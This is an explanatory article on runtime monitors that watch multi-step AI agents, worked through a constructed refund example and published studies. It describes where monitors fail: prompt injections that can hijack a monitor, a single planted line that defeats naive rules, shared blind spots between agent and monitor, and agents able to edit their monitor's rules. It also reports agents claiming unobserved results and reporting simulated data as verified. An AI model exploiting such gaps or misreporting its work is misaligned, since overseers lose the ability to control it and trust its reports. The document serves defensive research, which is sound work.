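# Runtime monitors for multi-step AI agent workflows, and the failures they share with the agents they watch

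## What a monitor of an agent workflow is and how it is scored

A runtime monitor is a check that runs alongside an AI agent and can interrupt it before it finishes its task. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search or a payment service, and a tool call is the model's request to run one. A workflow is a task that takes many such actions, each depending on earlier results, whether one agent or several carry it out. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents now run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision. A monitor does part of the work a human supervisor would otherwise do.

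Researchers usually divide a run into steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns. The steps in order make up the trajectory, the record of the run. The record can differ from what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

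### A refund sent to the wrong person

Consider a constructed example. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer named Anna Berg writes in.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's message | She wants her money back for her latest order, which arrived broken |
| 2 | Send a code to her email address and check the reply | Identity confirmed |
| 3 | Search for her name and open the first of two matches, account 4417 | The record of a different Anna Berg, with a different email address |
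| 4 | Open the latest order in account 4417 | A kettle, $84, delivered nine days ago |
| 5 | Look up the refund rules | Full refund for broken goods within 30 days |
| 6 | Work out the amount | $84, below the $100 limit for refunds without human approval |
| 7 | Send $84 to the card stored in account 4417 | Payment accepted |
| 8 | Tell the customer that the money is on its way and close the ticket | Message sent |

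Only step 3 is wrong. Steps 4 to 8 are what a careful clerk would do with account 4417 open. The order is real, the rules allow the refund, and the amount is right for that order. But the $84 went to a stranger, and the customer still has a broken purchase and was given a false assurance.

Engineers who study dependable systems divide such a mishap into a fault, an error and a failure, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the service was supposed to do. Here the fault is the choice of the first search result, the error is the wrong account number in the agent's working notes from step 3 onward, and the failure comes at step 7.

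The number spreads because later steps reuse it as if it were correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists a wrong ID among the small upstream errors that can spread unnoticed and leave work that is internally consistent but wrong. Real failed runs often look like this. In the software and computer-use tasks that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

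Simple checks on the finished run would not help much either. An illustrative test for a refund agent in Anthropic's guide checks for a verified identity, a refund of at most $100, a confirmation message, a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The run above would pass all five checks, so someone would still have to compare the account's email address with the address from step 2.

### What separates a monitor from other checks

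A runtime monitor has to reach its verdict while the verdict can still change the run. In the refund case, that means between the end of step 3 and the payment at step 7. If the monitor catches the mistake soon after step 3, the agent only has to open the other account, but once the payment has gone out, the shop has to ask the recipient to return the money.

The strictest arrangement puts the monitor between the agent and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call before it executes, works out the state that would follow, and then allows or blocks the call. Other monitors run only at intervals. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that checks the trajectory every few steps. When it finds an anomaly, it halts the agent and returns it to the point before the first bad step.

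Testing before release differs from monitoring. A developer might give the refund agent several hundred invented requests and count its mistakes to estimate how often it will err, but this doesn't stop any particular payment. Prepared tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, and before restoring it added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it evolves and can pause a session.

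Review after the run has the opposite limitation. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of developer documentation, describes scoring an agent's recorded decisions and tool calls to find where it did well or badly. The shop could learn from such a review that its agent mishandles duplicate names and fix the problem for later refunds, but this refund would already have been paid. Logging does even less. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes how the company's agent platform records each step's inputs and outputs by default and shows them on a dashboard. The mismatched email address would be in such a log within seconds of step 3, but the payment would still go through unless a person or program read the log before step 7 and had the power to stop it.

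A monitor that works during the run must judge from an unfinished record. Chen and colleagues formalize this by labeling each run 1 if intervention was needed and 0 if the agent could have proceeded alone. Only the complete trajectory settles the label, but the decision at step *t* may use only the history up to *t*. Agents repair many early errors, so some never matter. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs and excluded the one critical error in each. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the remaining 331 errors, while 31.4% persisted to the end. A monitor that stopped the run at every error would therefore often identify an error correctly but interrupt unnecessarily.

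### What a monitor may read

Whether a monitor can catch the refund error depends heavily on what its designers let it read. If it receives only the agent's actions, it finds a search for Anna Berg, then account 4417, then a payment to the card in that account. The sequence is coherent, and nothing in it indicates that there is a second Anna Berg.

Tool results would reveal the problem, since the search at step 3 returned two accounts with two email addresses. But they can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a web page or file, and text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads it. For this reason, the monitor in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The monitor, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code,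 the company's coding agent. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up. The same problem would arise with account 4417.

A third source is the agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) classifies monitors by whether they read the prompt, the final output or the reasoning as well. At step 3 the agent might write "two matches, I will take the first", which would reveal the error. But it might instead write "found the customer's account", and a monitor that trusts that sentence is less likely to catch the error than if it hadn't read it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the monitor's input because a persuasive rationalization could lead the monitor to approve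 a bad action. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results lowered performance on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. The monitor had the fewest misses when it was given tool calls without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Finally, a monitor may read internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its text. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not normally have. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, often detect trouble earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes systems that use probes to select interactions for more intensive review.

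A detector that reads a model's activations can catch different failures from one that reads its text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared the two on 144 failed customer-service runs by the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of good runs. Both detectors caught the same 62 failures and missed the same 36, a quarter of the total. The activation detector alone caught 18, among them well-formed tool calls with an invented order number. The text detector alone caught 28, typically short hand-offs to a human. Using both detectors would therefore have caught more of these failures than using either alone.

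### Scoring single actions

The miss rate is the share of bad actions, or of bad runs, that a monitor lets pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. AUROC measures how well the score ranks cases without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ten bad runs and ten good ones form 100 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the bad run has the higher score in 80 of them. A monitor in use needs a threshold, however,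 and two monitors with the same AUROC can have quite different rates of misses and false alarms once their thresholds are set.

Anthropic's monitor illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and missed bad actions. It first applies a fast filter that leans toward blocking, then reconsiders each flagged action with written reasoning. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The 17% comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on the kind of bad action. The same two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

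A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare bad actions are. Write *b* for the share of actions that are bad, *r* for the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* for its false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 actions include 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 83% of them raises 83 true alarms and misses 17 bad actions. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which adds about 400 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six is correct. The table varies the share of bad actions, and its last row uses the fast filter alone.

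| Bad actions | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 0.4% | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 0.4% | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93.4% | 8.5% | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |

Precision depends on how common bad cases are, unlike AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate, and test sets tend to inflate it. Naagarajan and Streif report a precision of 0.978 for a detector that combined several signals, on data in which 87% of runs had failed. At the same recall (0.632) and false-alarm rate (10%), they calculate that precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace that review.

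Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from current safety monitors were false alarms, raised on safe runs, across four pairings of monitor and dataset. True and false alarms had such similar scores that no threshold separated them cleanly. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and people who see many of them become less willing to respond to later alarms.

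### Scoring whole runs

A long run gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a run of 200 reviewed harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55).

The scores a checker gives to successive steps are generally not independent, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) notes. A monitor that flags one harmless command will probably flag it again ten steps later, so false alarms should bunch in certain runs. The average stays at 0.8 false alarms per run, but the share of runs with at least one could lie anywhere from 0.4% to 80%, depending on how much they bunch. *E-valuator* avoids the problem by defining the false-alarm rate as the chance that the monitor ever fires on a run that would have succeeded. It records the highest suspicion score in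 each of a set of successful runs and sets the threshold high enough that few of those scores exceed it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, a customer, the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, and the article does not give the number of reviewed actions per session. If each reviewed action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 26 reviewed actions per session would produce that figure from false alarms alone.

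The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If every alarm ended the run, the monitor in the calculation would stop more than half of all sound 200-action runs. Anthropic's monitor instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. The monitor stops the session and brings in a human only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

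### From scores to outcomes

None of these measures covers what happens after an alarm. Suppose the monitor halts the refund at step 7. The agent may search again, notice the second account and pay the right Anna Berg. This is a recovery, a run that succeeds only because of the intervention. In another run, the agent had the right account all along, but the alarm leads it to abandon a refund the customer was owed, which is a disruption. A monitor with a good AUROC could cause as many disruptions as recoveries, so the first thing to check about any monitor is whether running it improves outcomes.

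The second question is whether the 83% catch rate, measured on one collection of bad actions, holds for the mistakes that a particular agent makes. It may not, especially when the monitor uses the same model as the agent or a close relative. Such a monitor could receive both email addresses at step 3, choose the first match just as the agent did, and let the payment go through. This is a shared failure, in which the agent makes an error and the monitor misses it for a related reason. The more often shared failures happen, the smaller the improvement from monitoring, and the size of that loss has to be measured.

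## How monitors detect trouble and step in

A monitor has to decide whether something has gone wrong and then respond. Monitors use four kinds of detector: fixed rules over the sequence of events, a language model that reads the record, a classifier trained on past runs, and a statistical threshold on accumulated warning signs. Real systems often combine them. The choice of detector affects which failures a monitor shares with the agent. For example, a fixed rule cannot repeat an agent's misreading of two search results unless a language model supplies the facts that the rule checks.

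### Rules over the sequence of events

"No payment before an identity check" is a rule about order, and a very small program can enforce it. The program starts in a state labelled *unchecked* and moves to *checked* when an identity check succeeds. In *checked* it allows any action. In *unchecked* it allows anything except a payment. Computer scientists call such a program an automaton. They also write the same rule as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for order in time to ordinary logic:

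¬pay **W** verified

Here ¬ means "not" and **W** means "weak until". The agent must not pay until a check has succeeded, and if no check ever succeeds, it must never pay.

The refund run satisfies this rule, since the agent checked the customer's identity at step 2 and paid at step 7. To catch the mistake, the rule has to tie the check to the account that receives the money. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do this in a travel-booking example, where the agent must look up the distance before it books. Their monitor tracks each pair of cities separately, so a look-up for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. For the shop, the equivalent is

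¬pay(*a*) **W** verified(*a*), for every account *a*,

where verified(*a*) is true only if the agent sent its code to the email address stored in account *a*. The agent sent the code to the customer's own address, which differs from the one in account 4417. The monitor therefore refuses the payment at step 7, four steps after the error but before any money has moved.

Somebody has to write such rules, and several groups have built languages for the purpose. In *AgentSpec*, the language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed, a rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response to enforce. Their own example asks the user for confirmation before a bank transfer to anyone who is not a verified family member. A rule for the shop could look like this:

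```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger SendRefund
check
  !verified_address_matches_account
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer writes the condition as an ordinary Python function. In tests, checking conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while a whole run of the agents took 10 to 25 seconds, so the checks add little delay.

A bigger problem is that the rules may not cover every hazard. In ten categories of household hazard, AgentSpec rules stopped a robot agent from completing any dangerous task, and its completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of those same risks, so the result shows that the language can express such rules but gives little evidence about hazards that nobody described. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules instead, they reached a precision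 of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% on the household tasks. Some of o1's rules were too narrow. For a coding agent, o1 protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Other rules were too broad, such as one that banned pouring any liquid, even onto a houseplant.

MENTOR tries to make this work depend less on a developer's foresight by translating a company's written manual into formulas. One language model translates the manual, a second invents test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a program compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels until they agree or the process reaches a limit on rounds. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove that the formulas capture the manual. While the agent works, another model turns free text in tool results into the facts that the formulas use. In the refund case, that model could take the first Anna Berg in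 the search result to be the customer and record verified(4417) as true. The rule would then allow the payment because the model had made the same assumption as the agent.

Rules also depend on what the record contains. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) took recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and replayed them through a standard temporal-logic monitor. Five general rules each required earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as a deletion or a transfer. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

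The harmless runs set off alarms because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The rules' condition could therefore never be met, so they flagged every action of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have worked as well. More specific rules about where a payee's details had come from were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. However, a single planted line of text stopped a naive version of these rules from flagging 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring that the details come from the matching look-up prevented this without adding false alarms.

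### What a monitor that can only stop cannot enforce

Rules about the order of steps have a limit that a better rule language can't remove. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a mechanism can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

A monitor can base its decisions only on the steps taken so far. It cannot reject a run because of what might come later, so every violation must become definite after a finite number of steps. It also cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. The rule "no payment before an identity check" fits both conditions, because a payment made before the check breaks the rule at a definite step and no later step can repair it.

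A monitor cannot enforce the rule "The shop eventually pays every refund it owes" by halting the agent. However many steps pass without a payment, the agent might still pay at the next one, so there is no step at which the rule is definitely broken. Halting the agent would also prevent the payment. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which an automaton can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but cannot make the seller deliver it.

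A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot use a deadline to make it finish a task. "No more than 20 steps without the refund" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent in time, but the customer still doesn't get the refund. If the deadline is 20 minutes, the monitor cannot enforce it at all, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can stop the program and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. A coding agent that can edit the file holding its monitor's rules violates the second assumption.

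A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce more than one that can only stop the agent, because it can sometimes carry out a missing step itself. MENTOR uses a milder method, treating the agent's declaration that it has finished as another action and blocking it while a duty is open. This turns "eventually book the trip" into "never finish without a booking". The agent could still use up its steps without booking anything, so MENTOR also computes in advance, for each state of the task, which tool calls would make compliance impossible and which would advance an open duty. When it blocks a call, it also suggests a useful one. Agent-C, the monitor in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), likewise returns feedback that steers the model towards a compliant call.

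### A language model that reads the record

Even if nobody at the shop thought about duplicate names, a language model that reads the record could detect that the search returned two accounts and that the agent never compared their addresses. This is the main reason to use a language model as a detector. Developers usually give it a rubric, a list of the kinds of error to check for.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each reasoning step as another model writes it and interrupts at the first faulty one. The monitor is an off-the-shelf model whose prompt lists six types of faulty reasoning, including misreading the task and going in circles, and includes instructions not to flag mere exploration. In tests on chains of reasoning from standard benchmarks and from attacks on reasoning models, it located the start of faulty reasoning with 92%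 accuracy and let about 98% of valid reasoning run to the end. Those figures probably do not carry over to agents that use tools, where the decisive fact may be in a search result rather than in the reasoning.

The model can miss an early mistake if it reads only the most recent steps of the record. If it read only the last three steps, at step 7 it would see the refund rules, the amount and the payment, all of them in order, but not the search at step 3. The same thing can happen in real failures. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 failed runs on banking tasks by the model Qwen3.7-max. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. The earliest such mistake came a median of four required steps before the end, and in one run it came 26 required steps before the end.

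Reading the whole record at every check avoids this but gets expensive, because the model processes the early steps again each time. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the full record holds 100,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads it after every step processes about 10 million. Checking every fifth step reduces this to about 2 million. Reading only the last ten steps after every step takes about 1 million. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost but does not remove it.

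Checking less often can also cause problems, because a monitor may take longer to correct its own mistakes. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding run in which a model reviewed the agent's work every five steps. At step 10 the agent was looking at the faulty code, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the fault and told it to keep searching. The reviewer suggested a repair only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to give up.

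The same researchers object to using one model both to judge a run and to advise the agent, because a model asked for a correction tends to find something to correct. Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect signs of struggle, such as repeated actions, a long time in one phase of the work or a skipped test. It calls a language model only for advice, after a rule has fired. Detection is therefore repeatable and takes little compute. No rule would fire on the refund run, because the agent repeated no action and went through the phases of the task in the proper order.

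A language model is also the detector most exposed to shared failures, since it may accept the first match just as the agent did.

### A classifier trained on past runs

A classifier learns from examples and needs no written rules. The shop could collect several thousand finished runs, label each as a success or a failure, and train a small model to predict the label from the record. The activation probes mentioned earlier are classifiers of this sort. They are fast at run time because they only compute a score.

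The labels cause most of the difficulty, because a label for the final outcome does not identify which step was wrong. If the training procedure copies "failed" onto every step of the refund run, the classifier learns to treat reading the customer's message and looking up the refund rules as signs of failure. Steps 1 and 2 also look the same in runs that end well, so the classifier receives identical inputs with opposite labels and can learn from them only how often runs fail. It will do better on signs that accompany failure late in a run, but those are often consequences of an earlier mistake. In the banking failures that Zhao and colleagues analysed, a first mistake was followed by 3.2 further violations on average. Some outcome labels are also wrong, as the refund run's would be if the shop relied on the five checks described earlier.

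One remedy is to label individual steps. Earlier work reviewed by Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that, on mathematical problems, models trained on human labels for each step did better than models trained on outcomes alone. But such labels take a lot of human time. Developers can instead estimate them by restarting the agent many times from the end of each step and counting how often it succeeds. In the refund case, restarts after step 2 would often reach the right account and restarts after step 3 rarely would, so the mistake is in step 3. This method requires many extra runs and a test environment that the developer can reset.

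AgentTether's developers trained its detector only on successful runs, 21,143 of them, mostly from software and command-line tasks. They hid parts of each record and had the model reconstruct them. Steps that the model reconstructs badly count as suspicious. AgentTether applies this detector to a run after it has failed, then uses simpler checks during the next attempt. The approach can find unusual behaviour that nobody has labelled, but it seems poorly suited to the refund error, because opening an account after a search is also normal in successful runs.

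### Thresholds with a guarantee

A failed tool call is a bad sign, but successful runs contain failed calls too, so operators have to decide how many bad signs justify stopping a run. They also want to know how often that decision will be wrong. "Learn then Bet", Chen and colleagues' method, learns the signs from past runs and treats them as evidence in a betting game.

The learning stage starts from a pool of yes-or-no facts that a program can compute at each step, such as "this tool call failed" or "the agent has taken this action before". It joins facts with AND to form rules, and rules with OR to form a monitor. At step *t*, the monitor fires (*X*ₜ = 1) if any rule holds, and otherwise *X*ₜ = 0.

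At each step of every past run, the method computes the share of steps so far at which the monitor has fired. Counting from a chosen earliest step, it records the highest share in each successful run and the lowest in each failed run. It then searches for the rules that leave the widest gap between successes and failures, after excluding a fixed portion of awkward runs on each side (10% of successes and 60% of failures in the experiment). In the remaining runs, the share stayed at or below 0.68 for successes and at or above 0.88 for failures. The method used the midpoint, 0.78, as its reference rate *p*.

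In a new run the monitor starts with evidence *E* = 1 and multiplies it at each step by

exp(*λX*ₜ) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(*λ*)),

where *λ* sets the size of the bet. With the experiment's values (*p* = 0.78 and *λ* ≈ 0.328), a step at which the monitor fires multiplies *E* by about 1.065, and a quiet step multiplies it by about 0.768. The monitor stops the run when *E* reaches 1/*α*. The researchers set *α* to 0.01, so the threshold was 100. If the monitor fires at every step, *E* gets there in 73 steps. If it fires at 90% of steps, that takes about 150. At 78% the evidence tends to shrink.

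The formula makes the bet fair at the reference rate, meaning that the average multiplier is exactly 1 if the monitor fires with probability *p*. A gambler who starts with 1 and takes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100, however long the game lasts. The 1% limit therefore applies to the whole run, and the monitor can check at every step without raising it.

Two bounds follow. Suppose that all but a share *ε*₀ of successful runs keep an average firing probability of at most *p*. Then the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded is at most *ε*₀ + *α*. For misses, suppose that all but a share *ε*₁ of failing runs keep an average of at least *p*₁. The chance that a failing run is still going at step *t* is then at most

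*ε*₁ + exp(−*t* · *D*(*h*ₜ ‖ *p*₁)).

Here *h*ₜ is the firing rate at which *E* would just reach the threshold at step *t*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two rates are. The bound is useful only where *h*ₜ is below *p*₁. With the experiment's settings and *p*₁ = 0.88, the exponential term is about 0.38 at step 300 and 0.01 at step 500. The term *ε*₁ does not shrink with time. It was 0.6 in the experiment, so the bound would allow the monitor to miss up to 60% of failing runs even if the exponential term were zero.

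The rules and the reference rate come from data, so the full theorem adds terms for estimation error. It assumes that future successful runs statistically resemble past ones, that future failures statistically resemble past ones, and that leaving out one training run changes the learned monitor's behaviour only a little. A new model version or a different mix of tasks would break the first two assumptions. The bounds are proved under these assumptions, and the proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the proofs.

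The test used the small model Ministral 3 8B on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent has to fix reported bugs in real software. The method learned from 180 runs and made its decisions on the other 120, of which 22 would have succeeded and 98 would have failed.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 |
| Successful runs stopped | 0 of 22 | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
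| Runs that finished | 120 | 88 |
| Solved tasks | 22 | 19 |
| Solved share of finished runs | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

The monitor cut costs by a third, and a larger share of the finished work was correct. The agent solved three fewer tasks with the monitor, because stopping a run doesn't fix it. The false-alarm rate is based on 22 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 33%.

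The monitor stopped 29 runs that would have failed and 3 that would have succeeded. Since 82% of the runs were going to fail, stopping 32 at random would have caught about 26 failures and 6 successes, and random choice would do at least as well as the monitor about one time in ten. The savings are plausible for an agent that fails most of the time, but a better agent would have more successful runs to lose, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

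This monitor would not stop the refund run, which ends after eight steps, because the experiment allowed no stop before step 50. Allowing earlier stops would not help, because the agent had no failed calls and repeated nothing.

### Where a monitor attaches

Where a monitor attaches determines what it can still prevent. AgentSpec lets a monitor run checks before an action executes, after an action returns a result, and when the agent declares that it has finished. In the refund run, a check after the search at step 3 could add a note to the result, before the agent reads it, saying that two accounts match and their addresses differ. A check before step 7 could hold back the payment. A check on the closing message could at least prevent the false assurance to the customer.

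AgentTether can step in at two points. After a tool returns, it can append a correction to the result. After the agent writes a text reply, it can withhold that reply and insert a message in the user's role that sends the agent back to work. MENTOR can step in earlier, while the model is still writing its tool call, by making the words of a forbidden call impossible to produce and those of a useful call more likely. This requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token, which many commercial services don't provide. Without that access, MENTOR puts its advice in the tool's output.

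At all these points, the agent waits for the monitor's verdict. A monitor can also run beside the agent, as the one from *Beyond Content Safety* does, and interrupt when it finds something. The agent then loses no time on harmless steps, but the monitor may act too late. If it needs ten seconds to read the record and the payment takes one, it will report the mistake after the money has left. It makes sense to let the monitor run alongside while the agent only reads and searches, and to make the agent wait before it pays or deletes anything.

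When several agents share a workflow, a monitor can also check the handoffs between them. Suppose one agent identifies the customer and another issues the refund. If the first passes on only "account 4417, $84, approved", the record that the paying agent and its monitor read will omit the second account and the two addresses. A monitor at the handoff could require the verified address along with the account number. Schneider recommends giving each part of a distributed system its own automaton where possible, because each check then has to trust only one part. The refund rule is hard to split this way because it links an identity check by one agent to a payment by another, so its monitor needs reliable events from both.

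### What a monitor can do to the run

Interventions range from an advisory message to ending the run. AgentSpec supports four responses: stopping, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, and having the agent's model re-examine its plan. Chen and colleagues suggest others for a run in trouble, such as returning the best result so far or moving the task to a more capable model. The table applies the main options to the refund run.

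| Intervention | In the refund run | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Alert the shop's staff to the mismatched address and let the run continue | A person who reads the alert before step 7 |
| Advise | Tell the agent to compare the two addresses | An agent that follows the advice |
| Block | Refuse the payment and return the reason | Control over the payment tool |
| Act in the agent's place | Open the second account and show it to the agent | A rule that names the right action |
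| Hand over | Give the task to a stronger model | A new model that does not simply adopt account 4417 |
| Undo | Return to the end of step 2 | A saved state, and no lasting effects since |
| Pause | Ask a clerk to decide | A clerk who is shown both addresses |
| Stop | End the run with the ticket open | Someone to finish the refund |

When a monitor pauses a workflow for a person's approval, the safety of that step depends largely on what the person is shown. A clerk who reads only "Refund $84 to Anna Berg for a broken kettle, within the rules?" is likely to approve it. To check the request properly, the clerk would need to see the two email addresses side by side.

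In MENTOR's experiments, when a monitor blocked a call without giving advice, the agent could keep attempting blocked calls and never complete the task. Advice doesn't always work either, because the agent may ignore or forget it. Zhao and colleagues found that five tool calls after agents received their instructions, only 71% of reruns still complied with all of them.

### Irreversible actions and rollback

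A monitor has to check an irreversible action before it executes. Among the successful attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A monitor that holds each call until the check finishes could have prevented the attacks in the first two groups, but one that reads calls after they execute would have been too late for the second.

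When a check comes late, the monitor may still be able to roll the run back to an earlier point, as TrajAD does. This requires a saved copy of the earlier state that covers everything the agent has done since. The refund agent only reads between steps 3 and 6, so nothing in the shop's systems needs restoring. After step 7, a saved copy of the shop's database would restore the shop's books, but the $84 would still be on a stranger's card, and asking for it back is a new action that can fail. Similarly, restoring the files in a folder is easy, but it doesn't undo a message that a coding agent has sent to a colleague.

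The monitor also has to roll back the agent's own memory. If account 4417 remains in the agent's working notes, the agent may go straight back to it. But if the monitor erases everything after step 2, the agent will have the same information as before and is likely to choose the first match again. The monitor therefore has to remove the wrong account number from the notes and add an explanation of why it was removed.

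LivePlan avoids most of this by checking each action before it executes. If it blocks an action, it discards its provisional update of the record and gives the agent the advice. The environment has not changed, so nothing needs to be restored.

### Cooldowns and limits on blocking

A monitor that steps in too often can ruin a run that was going well. Each piece of advice takes up room in the agent's context and may pull the agent away from a sound plan. Language-model advice also costs money. Developers therefore add cooldowns, which are minimum gaps between interventions. LivePlan waits at least five steps after one piece of model-written advice before it requests another, and uses ready-made messages in between. AgentTether suppresses duplicate reminders, sends at most three of its general reminders in a run, and stops correcting the agent once it has completed the expected repairs, except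 to break a loop. However, a cooldown can delay advice that the agent needs, and the effect of instructions fades within a few steps.

Limits on repeated blocking keep the agent and monitor from getting stuck when the agent keeps proposing an action that the monitor refuses. After five refusals in a row, LivePlan lets the action through and attaches its advice. This is reasonable for the slips it blocks, such as submitting a repair without testing it, because a wrong refusal would otherwise stall the task permanently. It would be a serious flaw in the refund example, because an agent that kept proposing account 4417 would succeed on the sixth attempt. If the blocked action could do lasting harm, reaching the limit should instead refer the decision to a person, as in Claude Code, or end the run.

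## Tests on recorded runs: can a monitor find the fault?

Most published evidence about monitors comes from finished runs. Researchers collect the records, mark where each run went wrong, and give the records to a detector. The detector may be tested on whether it can tell that a run went wrong (detection) or identify the step where it did (localization). A monitor needs detection to interrupt a run at the right time and localization to roll it back to the right step. These tests take few resources, and the scores are easy to compare because every detector is given the same runs.

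### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents answer research questions with web and file tools. For each run, the study recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, any evidence against it, and any response. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs by reading each one in full and filling in a form with 38 fields.

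Faults occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision even though it had enough information. In 26%, it stated something it had never observed, such as the result of a look-up it had not done, and in 11% it misread or dropped a result.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the fault entered the run, like the second Anna Berg in the refund example. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

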